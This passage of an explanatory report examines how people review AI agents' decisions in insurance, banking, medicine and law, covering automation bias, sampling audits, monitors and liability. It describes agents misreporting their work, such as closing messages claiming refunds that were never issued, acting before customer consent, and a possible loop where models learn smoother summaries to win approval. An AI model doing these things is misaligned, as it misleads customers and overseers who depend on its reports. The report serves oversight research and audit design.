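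The effort needed to correct a mistake also matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked whether an AI had extracted the right values from tables in companies' greenhouse gas reports, a task much like checking a plumber's invoice against a claim file. They were less likely to correct a wrong value if correcting it took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If an insurer's software lets staff approve a denial with one click but requires a written explanation to overturn it, staff are probably less likely to overturn wrong denials.

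People don't always defer to an algorithm. Human-AI Coevolution, an online bibliography, summarises research on public-sector decisions. Participants overrode an algorithm when the evidence contradicted it, but selectively followed its advice when it matched ethnic stereotypes. If that also happens in insurance, a reviewer might reject most mistaken fraud flags but still approve the ones that fit her prejudices.

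### Professionals given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

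Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors whose recommendations included planted errors. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. Those averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group's top diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors.

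Most of these doctors reached the right diagnosis despite the bad advice, but some may not have seen it. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. A clerk who has to approve an agent's decision can't ignore it the way these doctors could ignore ChatGPT.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

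| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers wrote the suggestions, so the table shows how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how often a real product misleads them.

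An experiment in education may be the most relevant evidence on denied claims. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts students' work with a deliberately wrong score and told them that either a person or an AI had awarded it. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the objective rating if they thought it came from an AI than if they thought it came from a person. The supposed source made no clear difference when the score was too lenient. If claims reviewers behave the same way, they will correct an unfair denial less fully when it comes from an agent than when it comes from a colleague.

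AI World (2026) reports on a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues in which students completed six legal tasks. Students who used OpenAI's o1-preview produced deeper analysis, but their work contained more hallucinations than work done without AI. With Vincent AI, which draws on legal sources, the rate was about the same as without AI. The students could have checked their work before handing it in, so they either missed these hallucinations or didn't look for them. o1-preview is now an old model, and practising lawyers might check more carefully. None of these trials tested bank staff or claims handlers.

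### Drafts that a doctor sends or signs

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, published between 2023 and 2025. In real clinics, doctors made little use of the drafts, and nearly all needed editing before being sent. It was unclear whether the drafts saved time.

The edits suggest that doctors read the drafts, but they don't show that doctors find the errors. The drafts were generally longer than doctors' own replies, so a doctor might cut two paragraphs and add the patient's name but leave in a wrong dose. Researchers commonly measured how much of the text a doctor had changed, and by that measure this doctor would look like a thorough reviewer.

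The same problem affects clinical notes. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI note-taking software, cites a vendor's preprint in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes and the vendor's automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. If every note the automated reviewer flagged did contain an error, the clinicians missed at least 74% of the faulty notes. The share they missed could be lower if some of those flags were false alarms, and the vendor has an interest in making its reviewer look good.

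### Ten thousand cases in a week

Suppose an insurer's agent decides 10,000 claims a week and gets 2% of them wrong, and staff review every decision before it takes effect. Suppose also that these reviewers perform like the experts in *EduPanel* (2026), who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. Those experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

| | Agent was wrong | Agent was right |
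|---|---|---|
| Reviewer objects | 88 | 980 |
| Reviewer approves | 112 | 8,820 |

The insurer avoids 88 of the 200 errors, and the other 112 reach customers with a person's approval. In *EduPanel*, the experts caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest. At those rates, 90 of the insurer's errors would get through if all were large, and 142 if all were small.

The reviewers also object to 980 correct decisions, 11 for every error they catch. If each objection automatically reversed the agent's decision, the insurer would have 1,092 wrong decisions instead of 200. It therefore needs a second reviewer to check the 1,068 disputed cases more carefully. Because the agent was right in 92% of them, this reviewer may also start siding with the agent after a few weeks.

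Reviewers also have limited time. One who reads cases for 30 hours a week has about 11 seconds for each of the 10,000, and a team of five has 54 seconds. Spending two minutes on each case would take 11 or 12 reviewers, and spending 12 and a half minutes, the average for the doctors in Pakistan, would take about 70. The lawsuit over Cigna's batch denials alleges an average of 1.2 seconds per case, a pace at which one doctor could sign all 10,000 in about three hours and 20 minutes.

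A team with 54 seconds per case may catch fewer than 44% of errors. Errors were also far more common in the experiments. Half of the recommendations given to one group of doctors were wrong, as were 12 of the 50 given to the radiologists, whereas the insurer's reviewers would read an average of 49 correct decisions for every wrong one.

A fallible review can still be worth having. In this example it prevents 88 errors a week, and employees deciding the claims without the agent might get more than 2% wrong. But the insurer can't assume that a decision is right because a person approved it.

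### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They begin with a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared to step in when they are most needed. For example, an insurance adjuster who has spent two years approving an agent's decisions may have assessed few damaged ceilings herself in that time.

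Agents make review even harder, according to Mitchell and colleagues, because they produce long records of plans, searches and tool calls faster than anyone can read them. They also keep asking for permission, which leads to "approval fatigue", where people stop looking closely at what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success, and tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, the next version of the model may learn to write smoother summaries rather than make better decisions.

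There is good evidence that people over-rely on automated advice, and the trials above support this. The evidence that oversight damages a person's abilities over time is weaker. It consists of research into loss of skill and weaker critical thinking, accounts by programmers who find the work stultifying, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Writing an essay with AI is a different task from checking a claim, and Mitchell and colleagues call the study's result initial evidence. They present the feedback loop as a possibility and didn't run an experiment to test it.

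Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks its user to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. This is convincing for a programmer supervising a long task, but less so for a clerk approving a $35 refund, which is a single short decision. The clerk's problem is more likely to be the volume of work, such as having to make three hundred of these decisions in a day.

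Better explanations and logs would only partly solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that they help, but point out that reviewers rarely study every detail and that an explanation can itself be wrong. Changing the software also won't help reviewers who have too little time to check each case because their manager expects 300 approvals a day.

### How developers oversee their agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started work. They restricted what it could do, for example by listing things it must never delete, then drafted a plan with it and divided the job into small pieces. They rarely watched it work, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. They mainly reviewed the result afterwards.

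Even then they took shortcuts. Several checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. When they didn't know the subject, they tended to trust the agent. One, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another still read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on knowing exactly how the code worked.

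Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. The interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. Participants felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

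The interviews aren't independent support for Mitchell's argument, because the argument draws on them and Passi is an author of both papers. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

Claims reviewers can't do some of what the developers do. They can't check a decision by running it, as developers can with code. They also usually see a case only after the agent has finished, whereas the developers chose the tasks, planned them with the agent and kept them small. A claims reviewer has a minute for each case, while a developer may spend an hour on one piece of work that colleagues will depend on.

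Reviewers in these fields probably take the same shortcuts as the developers. An adjuster who reads the agent's summary instead of the invoice is doing what the developers did with the plan. A property specialist reviewing a medical file may also trust the agent for the same reason as the developer who was new to Go.

### Changes that improved review

In one approach, the reviewer decides before seeing the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it, although they note early evidence that people dislike systems designed this way. It also loses much of the time saved by using the agent, since the reviewer has to work through the whole case. An insurer could reserve it for expensive denials, or use it on a small sample to see how often its staff reach a different decision when they haven't seen the agent's.

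According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase reviewers' over-reliance on AI, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested several explanation formats with 101 American radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. An agent that denies a claim should probably make its explanation easy to check by quoting the relevant sentence in the invoice and clause in the policy, which the reviewer can compare in seconds.

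*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a newer trial, gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In three cases, the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. As a warning, half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three language models from different families. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true gain could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

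The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't show how much the light contributed. The light's accuracy also depends on the models behind it. They may be able to recognise a wrong diagnosis from a written case, but the LLM judges in Advani's tests were barely better than chance at telling whether an agent had issued a refund. A green light on a wrong decision could make a reviewer even less likely to question it.

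A firm can also have its staff review only selected cases and spend longer on each. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. The second was presumably better at identifying its doubtful answers, an ability that accuracy scores don't measure.

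If the insurer's five reviewers read 30% of the 10,000 claims instead of all of them, they would have three minutes for each instead of 54 seconds. Whether they would catch more errors depends on the selection:

errors caught = 200 × share of errors in the selected cases × share of those that reviewers catch

Suppose the extra time raises the catch rate from 44% to 70%. If the selected claims contain 80% of the errors, reviewers will catch 112, compared with 88 from a quick look at every claim. If they contain only 60%, reviewers will catch 84, slightly fewer than with the quick look. Selecting claims by the agent's confidence is risky because all the errors made with high confidence would reach customers without review.

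A firm can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, among the cases. They suggest giving a reviewer who misses canaries a break, a different task or more training. The firm needs to plant a fairly large number, because with only 20, a reviewer who really catches 44% of errors could easily score between about 20% and 65%. Even 100 would leave an uncertainty of around ten percentage points either way. Someone also has to remove every planted error that a reviewer approves before it reaches a customer.

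## How can a firm find errors in cases already marked as closed?

To find errors in closed cases, a firm needs evidence that the agent didn't produce, such as the ledger, a person's own reading of the file or the customer's next phone call. Which evidence works depends on whether the error is a false success, a corrupt success or a measurement gap.

Ordinary software monitoring is little help because it tracks only error messages, response times and whether the system is running. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that an agent can do well on all three while giving wrong answers. Of the verifiable public AI incidents in that paper, 53% were silent.

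### How known errors came to light

| Error | Who brought it to light | How |
|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank's misjudged job cuts | Employees and their union | They saw the phone queues |
| Sullivan & Cromwell's false citations | Lawyers on the other side | They checked the filing |
| Nursing-facility denials that insurers later reversed | Patients and doctors | They appealed |
| Medicare Advantage denials that met the coverage rules | Government inspectors | They had experts read a random sample |
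| Refunds that a company's policy didn't allow | Journalists at CNBC | They reported the case without naming the company |

The employees, lawyers and patients had something of their own at stake. Only the inspectors looked for errors in cases nobody had complained about. The table can't include errors that nobody noticed, so it doesn't show which route finds the most errors.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent incidents over eight weeks in a much smaller system, a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends its owner the results. People found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output and noticing, for instance, that a summary looked shallow. The failures had stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days, while more than 4,000 automated tests kept passing. This count understates how well the tests work, because it leaves out the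 errors they caught. Wu also built the system and so knew what it should produce, knowledge that a bank's customer lacks.

### Comparing claims with the system state

This practice is called reconciliation. In the refund example, software would take every closing message that promises a credit and look for the matching entry in the ledger. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a similar check to run after each action. The check only reads the records, so repeating it does no harm. It returns "true", "false" or "unknown", with "unknown" needed because databases can take time to update. A bank that treated a credit still in progress as missing might pay it twice, so it should check again the next day.

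The check also has to look beyond the agent's own records. If the agent wrote "credit issued" in the ticket's notes, a search of the ticket would only find that claim. *StateAct* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computer programs, gives a separate checker the original instruction and access to the machine, but none of the agent's messages or reasoning. The checker rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. Starting from the instruction also exposes omissions. If a customer asked for a refund and a change of address, and the agent mentioned only the refund, a check of the agent's claims would miss the address change.

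A firm also needs to check its statistics. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a live test of a conversational assistant with about 2,700 users in March 2026. In the new version, the share of replies that passed a user to an employee on request fell from 5.6% to 3.1%, but the rate of actual handovers fell only from 8.6% to 8.2%. A firm that counted only the replies would have thought that escalations had nearly halved.

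Reconciliation can find a false success before the customer does. It misses corrupt successes and measurement gaps, because the ledger is correct in both. It also has few records to check when an agent only gives advice. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about a referral programme for the company T-Tech and can look up records but not change them. In the paper's invented example of an error, the bonus *status* updates within 96 hours under the rules, but the agent tells the customer that the *bonus* will arrive within 96 hours. No database entry contradicts the agent's answer.

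### Checking the trace against the rules

A trace is the full log of an agent's messages, tool calls and their results. *Agents as Software* (2026) shows how software can check a trace. As the agent works, a monitor keeps a list of established facts: the customer has logged in, the order exists, the return has not been shipped. Under one rule, the shop must receive the returned goods before it issues a refund. When the agent tries to refund $127, the monitor checks the list against the rule and blocks the call.

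A bank could run the same kind of check over last month's closed tickets and list every credit the agent posted before the customer agreed, which would find many corrupt successes. It is harder to write a software rule that checks whether the agent described the policy truthfully, so a person or an LLM judge has to read the conversation, and confident closing messages can mislead a judge. A trace check can find a false success if the log shows an error or a missing tool call, but it won't show that the payment system rejected the credit overnight or that the customer's rent payment bounced.

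The checks can also fail without anyone noticing. In Wu's system, 67 checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time, because the program looked for their code in the wrong field. Wu discovered this only after deliberately breaking a rule and seeing that the new check for it didn't flag the violation.

### Reading a random sample

To find errors that no rule describes, people have to read cases. The size of the sample depends on how rare the errors are. If a share *p* of closed cases is wrong, the chance that *n* random cases contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that has to be 5% or less:

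n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Share of cases that are wrong | Random cases needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, a firm needs to review about 3/*p* randomly chosen closed cases, where *p* is the share of cases that contain an error. If that share is 1%, the firm needs 299 cases. The number is nearly the same whether it has 100,000 closed cases or ten million. This calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. If she catches only 44%, like the experts in the teaching-video study, she needs about 680 cases.

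Reviewers can find errors with much less reading if they sample by type of case. Suppose one kind of card dispute makes up 1% of a bank's tickets, and the agent gets a fifth of those disputes wrong but handles everything else correctly. Errors are then 0.2% of all tickets, so a reviewer sampling from all of them would need to read about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, compared with 14 if they sampled only those disputes.

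Measuring the error rate is much harder than finding one error. Before T-Tech's full launch, internal assessors read 722 random conversation excerpts without knowing which system had written them. An error counted only if at least three of five assessors put it in the same category. They found critical errors in 0.7% of the excerpts, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 1.6%. For an agent handling 100,000 such cases a month, that range means 300 to 1,600 cases with critical errors.

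Finer questions need even larger samples. One is whether a hospital's doctors and its model make mistakes on the same patients, in which case neither would catch the other's. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that requires shared errors to be no more than 1.2 times as common as chance would predict. Even a doctor and a model whose errors are independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000.

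A reviewer who has the transcript, the policy and the ledger can find both false and corrupt successes, but will miss a measurement gap unless the file also records what happened later.

T-Tech continued the reviews after launch and found errors, some of them minor, in 1,644 of 13,615 consultations (12%). This rate may not hold for all conversations, because Stoianov and colleagues describe random sampling only for the earlier tests. The usual indicators did not reveal these errors. In the four full weeks of monitoring, the agent closed 84% to 88% of conversations without an employee, average satisfaction stayed between 4.08 and 4.10, and the company recorded no operational incidents.

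### Why complaints and doubtful cases mislead

Reading complaints is cheaper and finds some errors, but it gives the wrong error rate. If 200 of 10,000 closed cases are wrong, perhaps 20 of those customers complain, along with 80 whose cases the agent handled correctly. An auditor who reads the 100 complaints finds an error rate of 20%, ten times the true rate of 2%, and misses the other 180 errors. If the agent learns to write more convincing messages, complaints will fall and the firm will think the agent is making fewer errors.

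The share of people who complain may really be that low. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It judged that 62,557 had failed. Users clearly showed that something was wrong in 12% of these, gave no sign in 79%, and gave mixed signals in the rest. Most conversations contained only one user message, which left little opportunity to object, but even in longer ones users gave no sign in half of the failures. These were general chats with old models, so the percentages don't apply to a bank.

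Customers who complain aren't typical either. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), 85.6% of the failures experienced by the users least skilled with AI were invisible, compared with 22.1% for the most skilled. A bank that learns from complaints will mostly fix the problems of customers who know how to object.

Satisfaction scores are also a poor guide to errors. In T-Tech's randomised test, assessors found at least one error in 25.9% of the conversations with an older scripted bot and 9.3% of those with the new agent. Yet customers rated the two about equally, with the agent slightly lower, and only 8.8% of the agent's conversations got a rating.

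An audit that reads only the cases the agent was unsure about goes wrong in a similar way, but a firm can correct for this if it also reads some of the others. Imagine that the agent marks 1,000 of 10,000 cases as doubtful. Staff read 500 of these and find 50 errors, then read 500 of the 9,000 confident cases and find five. Each doubtful case they read stands for two, and each confident case for 18:

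50 × 2 + 5 × 18 = 190 errors, or 1.9% of all cases

Simply pooling the two samples would have given 5.5%. Nearly half of the estimated errors are among the confident cases, but that part of the estimate is rough because it is based on only five errors.

If it is too expensive to have people read the whole sample, a firm may let a language model label it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a paper on content moderation, requires the model's labels to agree closely enough with the majority view of three people before anyone uses the results. After that, people recheck a random part of the sample every day.

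### Repeat contacts and later harm

A firm can also check whether customers contact it again, without reviewing the original conversation. In the randomised test, T-Tech's agent closed 80.8% of conversations without an employee, but the repeat-contact rate was 22% within a day, 29% within two days and 40% within five. Some of these customers surely had a new question. The older bot's rates were higher, at 34% within two days and 43% within five. The gap narrowed from about five percentage points on the second day to three on the fifth, perhaps because some of the agent's customers came back later rather than not at all.

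The length of time for which a firm counts repeat contacts therefore affects which errors it finds. The refund agent told its customer that the money would arrive within two days. If the agent never posted the credit, she will probably call on the third day, and a firm that counts repeat contacts for only 48 hours will record the case as a success.

Repeat contacts reveal some measurement gaps and the false successes that customers can discover. They rarely reveal a corrupt success, because a customer who got the right refund has no reason to call.

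To find harm that customers don't report, a firm has to search other records. A bank could look for bounced payments, such as rent, and new fees in the weeks around a closed ticket. An insurer could look for hospital admissions after a denial. Some of those admissions would have happened anyway, so the insurer needs a comparison group, ideally similar cases that it assigned at random to employees instead of the AI agent. Few organisations seem to plan for such work. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after launch.

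### Calling customers who didn't complain

Calling a random sample of customers relies least on the agent's account and is the most direct way to find a measurement gap. The landlord's $40 charge isn't in any bank record, but the customer will mention it if someone asks what the duplicate fee cost her. She can also say whether the refund arrived and whether the agent asked before posting it.

When a firm calls customers to find those who were misinformed, the caller should have the transcript and the policy at hand and ask what the customer now believes, for example about the deadline for disputing a charge. Customers still can't report a skipped identity check or a missing contract clause that hasn't mattered yet.

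Customers who don't answer are a serious problem. If a firm phones 1,000 customers and 15 of the 300 who answer describe an unrecorded loss, the rate is 5% among those who answered but could be anywhere from 1.5% to 71.5% among all 1,000. The extremes are unlikely, but the firm will learn more from making repeated attempts to reach 300 customers than from trying 1,000 once each.

### When most alarms are false

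Software can screen every closed case and send the suspicious ones to people. For example, a monitor might screen 10,000 cases, 2% of which are wrong, and catch 90% of the errors while wrongly flagging 5% of the correct cases.

| | Case is wrong | Case is right |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags it | 180 | 490 |
| Monitor passes it | 20 | 9,310 |

Of the 670 flags, 180 (about 27%) identify actual errors. The share is low because correct cases outnumber wrong ones by 49 to one. Even if the monitor catches nearly all the errors and flags only a small percentage of the correct cases, most of its flags are false. If only 0.2% of cases were wrong, fewer than 4% of the flags would identify actual errors.

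The monitor can still be worth using. At three minutes a case, staff need about 34 hours to read the 670 flagged cases, compared with 500 hours to read all 10,000. But reviewers who reject three out of four flags may stop looking closely. The firm should also keep reading a few of the cases the monitor passed, because otherwise it can't tell whether the monitor missed 20 errors or 200.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports tests of a simple detector of false successes in simulated customer service. When the detector flagged 5% of conversations, it caught 51% of the false successes, and 72% of its flags were correct. When it flagged 20%, it caught 89%, but only 31% of its flags were correct. About 7% of the conversations were false successes; at a bank with a lower rate, a larger share of the flags would be wrong. The detector did much worse when trained on airline conversations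 and used on retail ones, or the reverse. For high-stakes work, the paper recommends checking the system state directly.

### Stopping an error before the case closes

Finding an error afterwards may be too late if the agent has already sent the money. The Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025) argues for automated monitoring that follows an agent as it works, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or hands the case to a person. Its contributors come from universities, civil society and companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. According to the paper, such monitoring is needed more when an action has higher stakes or is harder to undo, and when the agent has more freedom and tools. The paper classes financial transactions and sent messages as irreversible, so both the credit and the closing message in the refund example would qualify.

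According to the report, agents are already expensive to run, and monitoring can add comparable costs. A badly calibrated monitor can also overwhelm staff or miss serious failures. With the monitor in the table above, the firm would delay 490 correct cases to stop 180 wrong ones. That may be reasonable for a large transfer but would be hard to justify for a $35 refund.

Simple software checks take very little computing time, but they may not detect many errors. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a check that withholds the agent's answer after two tool errors, or if the answer contains a number that no tool returned. The check took a few millionths of a second per task. With GPT-4o-mini, an old model, it cut wrong answers from 55.8% of tasks to 32.8%, but it withheld an answer in 33.5% of tasks. Withholding the same share of answers at random would have cut wrong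 answers to about 37%, so the check did only about four percentage points better than chance.

Published results from monitors in live use are scarce. OpenAI ran one for five months on tens of millions of its internal coding sessions, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. No real session triggered the most serious alert, and about 1,000 triggered a moderate one, many of them during deliberate tests. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported, as well as others they had not. Employees can report only the problems they notice, so this doesn't show what share of all problems the monitor caught.

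Srikumar, who leads the AI safety programme at the Partnership on AI, argues in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that restrictions on agents work only for failures that someone predicted, and that monitoring is meant to catch the rest. The results so far for a monitor of an AI personal assistant, reported in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), don't show it doing so. In a test, the monitor's fixed rules caught all six known errors but none of four new kinds. A language model reviews output only after a rule has flagged it, so it would not have seen the new errors. The monitor also reads only text meant for the user, and 16 of 24 past incidents had produced none.

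The monitor raised no alarms during 12 days of live use with its alerts switched on. Wu does not call this a success, because without any flags there is no way to calculate what share of them were correct. The monitor also had ten silent failures of its own, including a fault that would have recorded "ok" on a day when its report was lost. To check that the rules worked, Wu switched off the rule needed to catch each known error and confirmed that the error then got through.

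## Who is answerable when an agent wrongs a customer?

The firm that uses the agent is usually answerable, provided the customer can prove what the agent did and what harm it caused. The ruling lawyers cite most often concerns Air Canada's website chatbot. On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked it about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow retroactive applications. An employee later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay.

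Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was simply part of the website. The airline also said the chatbot's reply linked to the correct policy. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

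The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which requires that a firm carelessly gave a customer inaccurate information, and that she reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. (The two ticket prices in the decision add up to C$1,640.36, but the calculation uses C$1,630.36, so Moffatt seems to have received C$10 too little.)

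The decision has little force as a precedent. Business Law Today acknowledges that the decision didn't come from a court but still treats it as a reminder that companies remain liable for their AI tools. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for lawyers, Hedley (2024) calls it "a low-level decision" that analyses the problem superficially. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy, so a firm that produces its terms might fare better. And Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which a customer who talks to a voice bot won't have.

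A bank customer who never receives the $35 refund she was promised may not need this argument, because the bank charged the fee twice and owes her the money whatever its agent said. She would need it if what the agent told her caused the loss, such as a wrong deadline for disputing a charge.

### Who may refuse care

Health insurance has the most specific rules about who must decide. Since January 2024, a US rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or another suitably qualified professional must review a denial before the insurer issues it. In February 2024, the Medicare agency told insurers that they may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care, but may not stop paying based on that prediction alone. The plaintiffs in the nH Predict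 lawsuit allege that insurers made this kind of decision, though Lokken's insurer stopped paying in 2022, before the rule applied.

Several states have written similar rules for private insurers. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids software to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision. Texas bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly". Arizona requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent judgement.

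Arizona's wording comes closest to addressing doctors who sign denials in batches, since a signature alone wouldn't satisfy it. But none of these three laws sets a minimum time per case, so a regulator would have to show that a review of a few seconds wasn't independent. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to health plans in which employers pay workers' medical bills themselves, and these plans cover most Americans with insurance through a job.

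Home and motor insurance have fewer rules of this kind. A Florida bill would have required a qualified person to make every decision to deny a claim, including claims on homes and cars, but it failed in 2025. Older state laws still bar these insurers from unfair claims practices, such as refusing to pay without a reasonable investigation. More than 20 states have also adopted an NAIC bulletin stating that existing laws apply to decisions insurers make with AI.

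The homeowner with the burst pipe has a claim under any of these regimes because her policy covers the damage, no matter who misread the invoice. A law requiring human review might not have helped her, since an adjuster did sign the refusal. It also would not help a customer whom an agent wrongly persuades not to claim hotel costs, because there is no denial to review.

### Bank supervisors and the customer

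US supervision of banks' models grew out of a 2011 document, SR 11-7, which defined a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. It called for people who didn't build the model to test it and challenge its assumptions. This approach suits a fraud score well but is an awkward fit for a support agent, whose output is a conversation and a series of tool calls, and whose worst mistakes may be omissions. Separate guidance from 2023, which is easier to apply, makes clear that a bank remains responsible for work it hands to an outside company, so it can't send its customer to the vendor that built the agent.

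In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects large banks to keep an inventory of their models and to make a senior manager accountable for the risks. The Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones. The most important is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing customers foreseeable harm and to monitor the outcomes customers get. A bank that knows only its containment rate, the share of conversations its agent handles without passing them to a person, would have trouble showing that it monitors those outcomes.

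Supervisors enforce these expectations against the bank, but the expectations rarely give the customer a legal claim of her own. A British customer can't sue over a breach of the Consumer Duty itself, but she can complain to the bank and then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation.

### A lawyer's signature and a missing clinician

Lawyers have the clearest personal duty. In US federal courts, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal and factual claims. Courts have relied partly on this rule to impose sanctions over invented citations. The American Bar Association's 2024 ethics opinion on AI says that how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. The High Court in London was stricter about research in 2025, when it said that lawyers who use AI for it must check the results against authoritative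 sources before relying on them.

A lawyer who lets an agent drop an exception from a contract may have been negligent, but no judge will read the contract until there is a dispute. English law partly allows for this delay. A client can generally sue for negligence within six years of the damage or, if later, within three years of when she could have known about it, up to 15 years after the mistake. The clinic whose manager had an agent shorten its software contract has no such claim, because no lawyer was involved. It could try to recover its £780,000 from the company that sold it the agent, if the seller's own limit on liability allows it.

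Medical negligence law normally compares a clinician's conduct with what a competent colleague would have done. If no clinician saw the case, a patient would have to sue the hospital or company that ran the service, or the maker of the software.

An English case that didn't involve AI suggests how a claim against a hospital might go. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, but a nurse would have seen him within about 30 minutes. He went home after 19 minutes and suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court held that the hospital's duty of care included not giving patients misleading information about waiting times, even when the information came from staff with no medical training. It would be odd if a hospital could escape that duty by replacing the receptionist with an agent, but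 a court would still have to rule on that. The patient would also have to prove that earlier care would have changed the outcome. The man whose jaw ache turned out to be a heart attack would need records from both hospitals.

### What European law covers

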